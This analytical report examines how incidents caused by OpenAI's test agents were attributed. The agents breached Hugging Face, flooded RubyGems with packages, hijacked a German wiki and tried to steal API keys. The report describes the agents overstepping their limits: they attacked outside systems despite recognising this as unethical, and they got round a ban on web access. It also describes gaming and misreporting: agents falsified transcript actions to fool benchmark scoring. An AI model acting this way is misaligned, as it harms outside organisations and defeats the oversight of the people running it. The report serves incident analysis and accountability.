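The matching credentials alone would not have been conclusive, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. Both companies had connected the same storage account with their own intruder, which was much better evidence, and the server name pointed directly to OpenAI. They had also collected their evidence separately, whereas Microsoft and Anthropic had worked together before publishing their attributions of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks.

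The first public accounts still did not fully agree. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report includes all three, so the accounts probably differed because the companies had seen different things by then.

OpenAI had the internal records a model provider usually has, like those behind Anthropic's GTG labels, but had not made full use of them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI paused its hacking tests after a related outage in early July, then resumed them on 7 July. It now accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

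### Could an outsider have made the link?

Hugging Face came closest to identifying the attacker. Its evidence included the server name, although OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed it or understood whose server it was. Hugging Face also had a clue from 10 July, when its systems rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

Neither clue would have proved that OpenAI was the source of the attack. An intruder could have broken into OpenAI first and used its server to reach Hugging Face, making OpenAI another victim. That explanation probably seemed more likely before anyone knew that a laboratory's test could lead to an intrusion. Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI about the server, and the two companies were in contact by 17 July. But OpenAI would have had to search its own records for an attack it did not suspect.

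An investigator without Hugging Face's logs would have had much less evidence, and tracing the accounts would have led to the wrong people. The storage account belonged to someone whose credentials had leaked, and the agents had also worked from a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Even Hugging Face had to correct its account of who was involved. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face clarified on 30 July that the maintainers of ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's test.

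An outsider with Hugging Face's logs could have suspected OpenAI and perhaps shown that the traffic came from its server, but ruling out a human attacker required the agents' instructions and transcripts, which only OpenAI had.

### How many agents took part

OpenAI let three outside researchers see those records at its offices for a total of six days. They came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

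The researchers had roughly 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent. OpenAI had found most of them by searching for text that appeared whenever an agent used the board. To estimate how many were missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

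The figure of 700 is still an estimate. The transcripts were so long that AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found mistakes in the model's work and could not rule out that some of its output was deliberately deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the recorded agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small tests of a way to fool the benchmark's scoring, but better forgeries would have been harder to detect.

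The agents' names caused confusion too. Wijk and colleagues first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents used versions of it. The first had started the message board. The second, a newcomer with the same task, chose a similar name, then asked for the first agent's notes and received them. Someone who saw only the messages might have counted the two as one agent.

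On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, much as ShinyHunters does. At least 19 agents published keys, so the signatures could have helped an analyst follow only a small part of the group.

### One model, hundreds of agents or one company

News reports disagreed about the number of attackers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) attributed the breach to a single model in its headline, although OpenAI (2026) had announced "a combination of OpenAI models". A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported "two autonomous OpenAI agents", apparently treating each model as a single agent.

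| What counts as the attacker | Number | What the count gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol was also available to the public, whose copies had no part in the attack |
| An agent | About 700 | Brief runs of the same software look like separate attackers |
| The swarm | 1 | A temporary collection of agents looks like a lasting group |
| The company | 1 | It hides the number of agents and how they worked together |

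About 95% of the agents in the attack (roughly 665) ran on an internal research model, and 5% (roughly 35) ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Knowing which models the agents ran on helps developers work out which training produced the behavior, but it is a poor way to identify an attacker, because a stranger's agent with no other connection to the attackers could also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The case for calling the agents a swarm (many agents that act at the same time and share information or work) is much stronger. While it was active, the second PHASEONE agent issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents coordinated the attack itself, and the swarm developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions. By these measures, the swarm was better organized than the small teams that analysts call Scattered Spider.

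But the rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. OpenAI shut down the research model later that month. A similar incident could happen if another test has the same weaknesses, but giving the swarm an actor label would suggest that the same agents might return.

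The choice of unit can greatly distort an incident count. Suppose a database contains 1,000 incidents, of which 50 (5%) involve agents doing harm that nobody ordered. Adding the Hugging Face intrusion as one incident raises that share to 5.1%, and counting it once for each model raises it to 5.2%. Counting each of the 700 agents separately raises it to 44%, and a reader might conclude that rogue agents had become one of the main causes of harm.

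The intrusion is best counted as one incident. The 700 agents came from the same company's test, ran on two models and copied each other's discoveries, so their failures were not independent, just as ARTEX's five traces were not independent clues. The description of the incident should include the number of agents to show how large the attack was.

Counting by victim could give five incidents, because OpenAI found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. The incident's start and end are also uncertain. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model broke into OpenAI's own systems using material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone compiling a database would also have to decide whether to count the GemStuffer uploads separately. These were earlier uploads to the code library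 RubyGems that researchers later traced to OpenAI's agents.

The company is the most useful unit for assigning responsibility. OpenAI was the operator because it set the agents running, and it was the only party that could stop all of them. It still does not belong in the adversary corner of the Diamond Model, because nobody at the company seems to have wanted to attack Hugging Face. Analysts normally leave that corner blank until they learn who was responsible, but in this case they should leave it blank even though they know.

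### Cause, intent and answerability

The agents' actions and several of OpenAI's decisions caused the intrusion. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities, and it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The benchmark also contributed, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

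The agents could have cheated without attacking anyone, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never used such a scorer.

On 21 July, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He was then relying largely on OpenAI's account, and the two companies were investigating the incident together. Better evidence came in August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness in each test program. An order to attack Hugging Face would have contradicted those instructions.

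Delangue's statement was about OpenAI and does not establish what the agents were trying to do. In July, Forlini's article suggested that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One of Hugging Face's investigators had noted that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud services, they requested only a simulation. This is good evidence that they were not trying to cause damage, but the transcripts contradict the suggestion that they didn't know they were hacking. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway to help the others cheat.

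OpenAI may be held responsible for the harm even if nobody there intended it. The strongest argument for holding it responsible is that its staff had seen agents misbehave before the attack and let the tests continue. The strongest argument against is that the trouble they had seen was inside OpenAI's own network, and the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. No outsider has settled this question. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover the quality of its safeguards or its own investigation, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

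### The lawsuits and the European inquiry

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's computer crime law, which covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. It also cites a California law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm".

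This second law removes the most obvious excuse, but LASST apparently still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's argument that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. The 27 June alert supports that argument, though knowing that agents are misbehaving in a test is different from knowing that they will attack another company. The law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff here is LASST rather than Hugging Face, so the court may have to decide whether the law applies. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

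California filed its own lawsuit in November. OpenAI objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers an accident during a company's internal research. The European Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

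In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as an investigation, but in December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

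The Act exempts research, and because both companies were running tests, some lawyers doubt that it covers these cases. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument does not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face, or on how many agents took part.

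## GemStuffer: a campaign later traced to OpenAI's agents

Two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents disrupted RubyGems, the main public registry where programmers publish and download packages, called gems, for the programming language Ruby. Hugging Face learned who was responsible within days of announcing the attack, but RubyGems waited four months to find out. By then, security companies had published detailed accounts describing an attacker with a plan.

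*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the agents' first package to 5 May 2026. The agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new users on 12 May. The next day, it reported that the flood had ended and it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened registration on 16 May. The agents published five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

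Many of the packages contained code that fetched web pages from three London councils and packed them into new gems. The pages held meeting calendars and agendas that were already public on the councils' websites. Analysts could tell what the code did but not what it was for.

### What Socket inferred from the code

The security company Socket named the activity on 13 May. In *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, Edwards (2026) used "GemStuffer" for a campaign and did not claim that a group of that name existed. Edwards offered four possible explanations: spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, a deliberate test of how to abuse a registry, or an automated scraper (a program that copies web pages) using RubyGems for storage. The scraper explanation was close to what OpenAI later described.

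When Edwards turned to the details of the code, however, most of the inferences were about a skilled person with a strategy.

| Trace | What Edwards inferred | Likelier explanation now |
|---|---|---|
| The code saved web pages as raw bytes, which avoids errors with unusual characters | A "confident, experienced" Ruby author | A language model had learned the same habit |
| The code set the file permissions that the publishing tool requires | Someone had tested the technique | An agent knew the rule or learned it from a failed attempt |
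| Different samples used different API keys | A strategy to survive the loss of one key | Many accounts each had their own key |
| One package was called "lambeth71b" | "71b" was a campaign identifier | The agent needed a name that nobody had taken |
| The code collected council pages in bulk | Perhaps a show of ability against government systems | The agents' tasks called for information on those pages |

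Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the last column. Kitts and colleagues had no access to the agents' written reasoning and do not know why the agents chose RubyGems.

Porter's likelihood ratio shows the flaw in the inference about experience. Suppose 60% of experienced Ruby programmers would save the pages as raw bytes, compared with 5% of beginners. The ratio is then 12 in favor of an experienced author, which is fair evidence against a beginner. But if a language model would also do it 60% of the time, the ratio between an experienced programmer and a model is 1, so the detail is no evidence that the author was a person.

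Edwards may have been right about the testing, since dozens of the package names contain the word "test" and the agents had evidently tried things out. The inference about the keys looks weaker. Edwards listed three keys and suggested that two would keep working if RubyGems cancelled the other, but a code sample in the same report contains a fourth. Mend.io, a security company that helps protect RubyGems, found that the attacker had created thousands of accounts and registered keys for them, so different samples could contain different keys without any strategy behind it.

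Edwards also assumed that someone had planted the code on victims' machines, and advised readers to find out how it got there. Kitts and colleagues later found that the agents had run code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a website that automatically builds documentation for gems. Edwards's list of traces included two file names containing "yard", the name of a Ruby documentation tool, and a file path containing "rubydoc". It was easier to establish where the code had run than how experienced its author was, and these clues would have led to RubyDoc.info.

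### "Someone planned this"

Mend.io was more certain than Socket. Its account of the response, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, describes "a single actor" trying to overwhelm the registry by creating accounts faster than RubyGems could check them. It infers that "someone planned this" from the large number of packages that contacted British government websites.

The repeated visits to the same websites were good evidence of a common cause, which could have been a human planner or a set of similar tasks. If hundreds of agents receive questions about council meetings, they will visit the same few websites even if nobody picked those councils as victims.

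Shared tasks can also explain why there were so many packages. The agents used some packages to fetch pages and others to bring the results back, so many lookups would produce many packages. Mend.io thought the empty packages might be preparation for a later attack or noise to exhaust the reviewers, but some may have been tests.

Mend.io was partly right, since AI agents plan their steps and OpenAI had given these agents their tasks. But there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI planned to flood RubyGems. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* that, according to OpenAI, the agents were not supposed to have web access and used RubyGems as a makeshift browser. Analysts were unlikely to guess this motive in May, because a person who wanted to read a council's calendar would have opened the council's website.

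Other writers soon dropped Edwards's doubts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *GemStuffer* (2026), a security briefing issued the same day, blamed "threat actors", rated the threat high and described the campaign as targeting British government infrastructure. Two weeks later, an article on Blizine (2026) advised organizations to think about "what the attacker might be planning next".

Reports disagreed even about the target. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* identified it as RubyGems itself, while Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* identified it as mainly Mend.io. The confusion probably came from a post by Maciej Mensfeld, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), which said the packages were "mostly targeting us". Mensfeld works for Mend.io and also belongs to the RubyGems security team, so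 "us" could refer to either.

In May, Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the organization behind RubyGems, called the flood a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign" from newly registered accounts. Of the descriptions given that month, this plain one held up best. It told users what was happening and which accounts were involved, and it did not depend on a theory about the motive.

### The agents on a German wiki

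The best clue to the packages' origin came from DseWiki, a volunteer-edited German programming wiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there in May and June, using it as a message board. According to *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026), the agents asked each other for answers and pooled their results while working on a timed web-lookup task.

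Moderators spent part of June deleting the pages. One agent noticed and told the others where to look if its page disappeared. But nobody publicly identified the agents until late August, when Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd went looking for unauthorized AI activity.

The agents had signed pages with names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Both clues are weak evidence, because Azure has many other customers and a forger could quickly have chosen those names and used Azure.

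Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI then confirmed the wiki agents were its own. This gave researchers a known example of how OpenAI's agents behaved on lookup tasks, which they could compare with the unexplained packages on RubyGems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, and Deutscher describes them as a different set.

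### Testing the September attribution

Kitts and colleagues published their attribution on 11 September, a week after news of the wiki. They talked to RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, but based their analysis on packages that anyone could examine. In the Hugging Face case, an outsider would have needed private logs even to suspect OpenAI.

| Evidence | What it shows alone | Could someone fake it? |
|---|---|---|
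| A detector judged sample packages to be 100% AI-generated | A language model probably wrote them | Easily, with any model |
| Hundreds of package names contain "oai" | Someone or something chose those letters repeatedly | Easily |
| Fifteen packages list "oai" as their author, and one has a contact address containing "openai" | Little more than the package names do | Easily |
| The June packages sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents | The same agents were at work, or others with the same tasks | Only by someone who knew about the wiki activity in June |
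| OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems | OpenAI's agents were involved | Not by an outsider |

The detector's result has almost no bearing on whether OpenAI was involved, because a criminal using a coding assistant would also have produced AI-written packages. Kitts and colleagues accept this and present the result only as evidence that AI agents were involved.

The package names are more informative. Three random letters have a 1 in 17,576 chance of spelling "oai". A ten-letter name has eight places where those letters could appear, so about one name in 2,200 would contain them by chance, or roughly one in a set of 2,000 packages. Hundreds of the packages had names containing "oai".

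However, the hundreds of names should count as only a handful of separate decisions to use the letters "oai". Many follow a simple pattern, such as "oailm1", "oailm2" and "oailm3", so a few agents that had settled on a naming scheme could have produced long runs of them.

The letters "oai" in the names are also ambiguous. Programmers often use them as short for OpenAI, including programmers who only pay to use its models, so the names fit a customer's agent running on an OpenAI model almost as well as they fit OpenAI's own agents. They could even fit another company's model, since a model trained on ChatGPT's answers may wrongly describe itself as OpenAI's. An agent's statement about its maker is evidence of what was in its training data or instructions, and it can be wrong even if nobody meant to deceive.

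A false flag was also possible, but it would have been strange, because someone trying to frame OpenAI would presumably have wanted people to notice. Neither Edwards nor Mend.io mentioned the "oai" names in May, and nobody came forward to point them out. The forged header in Olympic Destroyer, by contrast, was the kind of evidence malware analysts look for.

Willison finds the overlap with the wiki the most convincing part of the case. The overlap would have been hard to fake, because the June packages appeared more than two months before the researchers found the wiki activity. A forger would have had to discover the wiki before the researchers did, work out which files the agents wanted and request the same ones, all without telling anyone.

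The 49 shared files link the wiki only to the June packages, which were about 4% of the total. The agents in May sought different files, mostly from British councils. Kitts and colleagues connect the May packages with the wiki because the files were similar to those the wiki agents sought, and because 1,397 packages mention a web retrieval service that the wiki agents also used heavily. Anyone can use that service, so this link is much weaker. Another company's agents would also have looked for the same 49 files if the lookup tasks came from a test that several AI companies use.

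OpenAI's statement settles most of these doubts. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet". OpenAI had records that outsiders lacked and no obvious reason to accept blame falsely. It also promised to keep investigating as part of a review of agents' activity "during training and evaluation", so the agents were probably not a customer's.

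The statement does not say how many of the packages came from OpenAI, or which ones. RubyGems still says that it cannot establish from its own evidence who wrote them. This is compatible with the statement, because RubyGems can see accounts and uploads but not the instructions that led to them. The combined evidence that OpenAI's agents took part is very strong, and the evidence that they were responsible for all the packages is good but less complete.

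The headline of Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) attributed the claim to researchers, while Muncaster's headline stated it as fact. OpenAI's confirmation justified Muncaster's headline on who was responsible, but OpenAI had not accepted the word "hacks".

### Keys, numbers and what OpenAI knew

The most serious dispute is over whether the agents stole anything. Deutscher reports that they tried at least six times to exploit an unknown flaw in RubyGems that could expose other users' API keys. An attacker with a stolen key might have been able to publish a new version of someone else's package, which programmers who trusted the package could then have installed.

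RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts succeeded, and Kitts and colleagues say they do not know whether any did. Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack* describes a review of the code by Aaron Patterson, one of Ruby's core developers. The code looked for a key and, if it found none, used one that the package already contained. An upload after one of these attempts therefore does not prove theft, because the agent could have made it with its own key. RubyGems discovered the flaw independently and fixed it in July, so it had to look for signs of theft after the fact and could have missed a theft that left no record.

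OpenAI described the agents' tasks as "benign". The tasks may well have been, since looking up a council meeting harms nobody, but trying to take other people's keys is not benign, whatever the task. OpenAI does not mention the keys in its statement as Muncaster quotes it.

One agent described its program in a code comment as a "malicious crawler/exfil" ("exfil" is short for exfiltration, or taking data out of a system without permission). The comment is better evidence that the model identified its method as one attackers use than that it intended harm, though an analyst in May could easily have read it as a confession. A model's comments about its own code can also be false, as JADEPUFFER's imaginary backup showed.

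The number of packages in the flood is also uncertain. Mend.io wrote of tens of thousands, Kitts and colleagues counted just over 2,000, and RubyGems reported removing more than 500. The figures may differ partly because some cover attempted uploads and others cover published packages or removals. But if tens of thousands of packages were published, the September report explains only a small part of the flood, and someone else could have been responsible for some of the rest.

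It is also unclear when OpenAI first knew. Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison thinks OpenAI either still could not find the incident in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or had found it and chosen not to contact RubyGems. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether this was a failure of monitoring or a failure to warn a victim.

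### What the name GemStuffer was good for

The name "GemStuffer" remained usable after the campaign was traced to OpenAI's agents because it describes what happened to the gems rather than who was responsible. Kitts and colleagues, Muncaster and others could keep the name and use it to refer readers to the May reports. If Socket had named the campaign after a supposed gang, analysts would have had four months to attribute a history and a motive to that gang, and someone would then have had to explain that it never existed.

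Socket also published a list of packages and technical traces under the name GemStuffer. RubyGems could remove those packages, and companies could search their networks for the traces, without knowing who had written the code.

The name "GemStuffer" now covers more activity than it did at first. Edwards applied it to 155 packages and versions, and said only that this activity appeared to overlap with the wider flood. By September, Constantin (2026) was using it for the entire episode in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. The name "Winnti" broadened in much the same way, but the change seems to have done less damage here because OpenAI's agents were probably behind both the original cluster and most of the rest.

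Extending the name to everyone who uses the same technique would be riskier. In June, someone uploaded 14 gems containing a person's entire password vault, which a malicious browser extension had stolen. Mend.io's *RubyGems supply chain attack* reports that the thief used the registry to store the stolen data, much as the agents had stored council pages. An analyst who grouped attacks by technique might have added this theft to GemStuffer. After September, OpenAI would then have appeared responsible for stealing someone's passwords, although nothing published connects its agents with that case.

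### Correcting the May reports

The earlier lists of packages and the advice to remove them were still useful after the September findings. The account of the author needed correcting, including its claims about an experienced programmer, spare keys and a plan against the British government.

Gridinsoft, the security company that published Adlam's article, rewrote its report on the May incident to explain the lookup tasks, include RubyGems' doubts about the attribution and note that the registration freeze is over. The changes help anyone who finds the page through a search engine, but readers can no longer see what the company believed in May or how far it was mistaken.

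Socket had corrected an earlier mistake differently. In August 2025, it reported that an attacker had withdrawn a set of malicious gems. After talking to the RubyGems security team, it published a separate correction by Gooding (2025). A separate post preserves the original and explains the error, but people who read only the original may never learn of the correction. It would be safest to combine the two methods by leaving the May text in place, putting a dated correction at the top and marking each inference that no longer holds.

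Even that would not reach every copy. Tech Jacks Solutions issued its briefing as a document that people could save and forward, and other websites reposted news articles from May. Those copies may circulate for years with the campaign still attributed to an unnamed threat actor.

Malware databases needed less correction because their entries made fewer claims. OffSeq's *Malicious code in agentoaitestabc123 (RubyGems)* records that the package was malicious and does not name an author. Strobes' *MAL-2026-8174* (2026) does the same for "oaidx6135652", which it dates to 7 July, nearly two months after the flood. Both entries were still accurate after the September report, but a programmer who looked up one of these packages would not learn from its entry that hundreds of others had similar names, or that OpenAI had confirmed its agents' involvement. A link to the report would fix this.

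## What AI incident databases record about who was responsible

Most AI incident databases have fields for who built an AI system, who used it or who was harmed by it, unlike the malware databases that listed the RubyGems packages. Researchers count the entries, so a doubtful name in one record can become part of a statistic.

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, a public archive. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news stories automatically, as described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to reclassify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The newest collection, hackingincidents.ai, tracks cyberattacks that used AI. Its aim was to learn how much attackers really use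 AI, according to Miessler's *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026).

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | Miessler's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public reports, mostly news, that people submit | News articles collected by Event Registry, a news platform | The AI Incident Database's reports | Reports by AI companies, security companies, governments and the press |
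| Unit | An event or connected episode | A cluster of articles about one event | An incident in the AI Incident Database | One attack operation |
| Responsibility | Alleged developer and deployer | Neither is among the fields OECD lists | Human, AI or other, plus intent | The model, and how much of the attack it ran |
| Harm | Harmed or nearly harmed parties | Type of harm and affected stakeholders | Type and severity of harm | No separate field among those Miessler lists |
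| Coding | Human editors | Language models | Language models, with spot checks | Miessler's site, using three grades of evidence |
| Corrections | Editors revise records and merge duplicates | Models write each summary once | Feedback form and changes to the models' instructions | Readers submit corrections |

The OECD's process is the least able to incorporate later findings. As of September 2025, OpenAI's models decided whether an event was an AI incident and wrote its title and summary from three articles. The monitor kept collecting articles for four days, and the OECD warned that anything published later would probably become a separate event. OpenAI confirmed its part in GemStuffer four months after the flood of packages. Under these rules, coverage of that confirmation would probably have become a second entry, while the first would still have listed the attacker as unknown.

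### Alleged developers and deployers

The AI Incident Database does not try to establish who was responsible. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors that it records public allegations and does not judge every factual claim. This is sensible for a small team that cannot question witnesses or inspect servers. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that the database's founders were more cautious and gave incidents numbers but no titles, because accounts change and participants would struggle to agree on wording. Editors now write titles, which makes records easier to find but requires editors to choose how to describe who did what.

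The guide defines a deployer as whoever selected, operated, authorized or intentionally used the AI system. That covers both attackers and companies whose systems were attacked. In February 2026, someone exploited an AI workflow at Cline, which makes a coding tool, and published an unauthorized version of its software. The record lists both Cline and "Threat actors" as deployers, and also lists Cline as a harmed party. Both deployer listings fit the definition, but reading the field as a list of culprits would mean blaming Cline for an attack on its own systems.

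JADEPUFFER appears as a deployer in incident 1578 beside "Agentic threat actors", "Ransomware operators" and "Cybercriminals", which makes at least four deployers for what was probably one operator. Atherton and McGregor recommend pairing a specific name, which makes a record precise, with broader classes, which make it comparable with others. This helps with searching but makes counts of deployers unreliable. The classes can also be too broad to be useful. For example, "Chatbot users", a category that includes over a billion people, appears as a deployer in the record for GTG-87001, Anthropic's label for a weapons cell in northern Yemen.

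### Four names for people nobody has identified

Some of the broad classes overlap. The examples below come from the AI Incident Database's pages *Threat actors*, *Unknown threat actors* and *Malicious actors*.

| Listed deployer | Some of the incidents it joins |
|---|---|
| Threat actors | The unauthorized Cline software, stolen Taiwanese personnel records, the Yemeni weapons cell |
| Unknown threat actors | Phishing with the presentation tool Gamma, malicious add-ons for OpenClaw |
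| Malicious actors | A fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, fake images of Hurricane Helene, automated spam |
| Unknown actors | The same hurricane images, sexual deepfakes of Hong Kong exiles |

The only known connection between the people behind these incidents is that an editor labeled them all "Malicious actors." A reader who took the label for the name of a single group would wrongly conclude that the group had gone from moving the stock market to obstructing disaster relief, much as the invented group Iron Heron moved from banks to hospitals.

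The opposite mistake occurs too. An August 2026 copy of the database lists three unknown deployers for the Gamma phishing campaign: "Unknown threat actors", "Unknown threat actors leveraging Gamma" and "Unknown AiTM phishing campaign actors". (AiTM stands for adversary-in-the-middle, a way of intercepting logins.) The record gives no reason to think there were three groups. It also lists Gamma as a developer, an implicated system and a harmed party.

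The current guide, from October 2026, tells editors to stop using tags like "Unknown Actor" and either choose a role that the evidence supports, such as "scammers", or leave out the name. It lists old "Unknown" tags as the first thing to clean up in the database. This work may have begun, since the page headed "Malicious actors" still has "unknown malicious actors" in its address.

Merging entities to clean up the records is risky because an editor cannot undo a merge through the ordinary interface, and Atherton and McGregor warn that similar names may belong to different entities. A wrong merge would repeat the alias errors around Winnti. Even a correct merge changes the totals when no new incident has happened, so Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to note the date they took their data.

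### "China-linked", and a programmer's name

Incident 1646 is about the theft of more than 2,564 personnel records from Taiwan's government in July 2026. Its title refers to "Suspected China-Linked Hackers". According to the description, Taiwan confirmed an AI-assisted campaign from overseas but did not attribute it to China, so the suspicion came from someone else. However, the deployer field lists "China-linked threat actors", without "suspected".

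The same tag appears on the ConnectWise attack, which Microsoft formally attributed to Storm-0940. A researcher who filters the database by this tag will get a suspicion and a company's attribution as if they were equally well supported. The word "alleged" in the field's heading doesn't distinguish them, because it applies to every deployer, including any that a court has convicted. The guide requires editors to match the sources' level of certainty when they use terms like "state-linked", which is much easier in a sentence than in a tag.

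Incident 1646 also lists Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, as a developer. The attackers reportedly used a framework built on OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes. Nothing in the record suggests that Steinberger knew about the attack. He is listed because the guide defines a developer as anyone who built the technology. Atherton and McGregor stress that a developer may have done nothing unlawful.

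However, the database automatically displays entities that share an incident as "related", so Steinberger's name appears on pages about threat actors. The guide tells researchers not to infer a partnership from this, but someone who arrives from a search engine may never see it.

The best argument for naming developers is that it helps people find out whose products keep causing harm, but for free software the product's name does this just as well, and the record already lists OpenClaw as an implicated system. The database is also inconsistent about naming developers. Its record about malicious add-ons gives the developer as "OpenClaw" and doesn't mention Steinberger. One ARTEX record names the programmer Autumn-27, while two others list only "ARTEX developers". Using the group label seems better when strangers have misused someone's code.

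The guide is more protective of victims. It recommends listing a general class over individual names and advises against naming people whose identity adds nothing to the account. Older records do not always meet this standard. For example, the record about sexual deepfakes of Hong Kong exiles has a separate entry for an exile's wife and identifies her through her husband's name.

### When one report becomes one incident

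In August 2025, Anthropic published a report on several unrelated misuses of Claude. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201*, in a copy from February 2026, combines three of them in one record: an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations, North Koreans obtaining remote jobs by fraud, and the sale of AI-written ransomware. The record's fields list three kinds of deployer and six kinds of victim, but don't show which deployers harmed which victims. The record uses the report's publication date as the incident date, although Anthropic had disrupted the extortion campaign in July.

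The North Korean scheme also had its own older record, with 39 reports. Someone counting records could therefore count that scheme twice, but count the extortion and the ransomware sales together as one incident.

Deciding where an incident begins and ends can be hard. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for each family. They also complain that journalists sometimes merge events into a larger story and omit the details editors need to separate them. Such merging does not explain incident 1201, because Anthropic had described the cases separately. The current guide warns editors against letting a source decide the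 boundary of an incident, and a new record like this one would be hard to justify under it.

Incident 1054 in the AI Incident Database covers four cases from an earlier Anthropic report, while Miessler's tracker has separate entries for at least three of them: the testing of stolen passwords for security cameras, a recruitment fraud and a beginner's malware. Both choices are defensible, but the two collections' totals can't be meaningfully compared.

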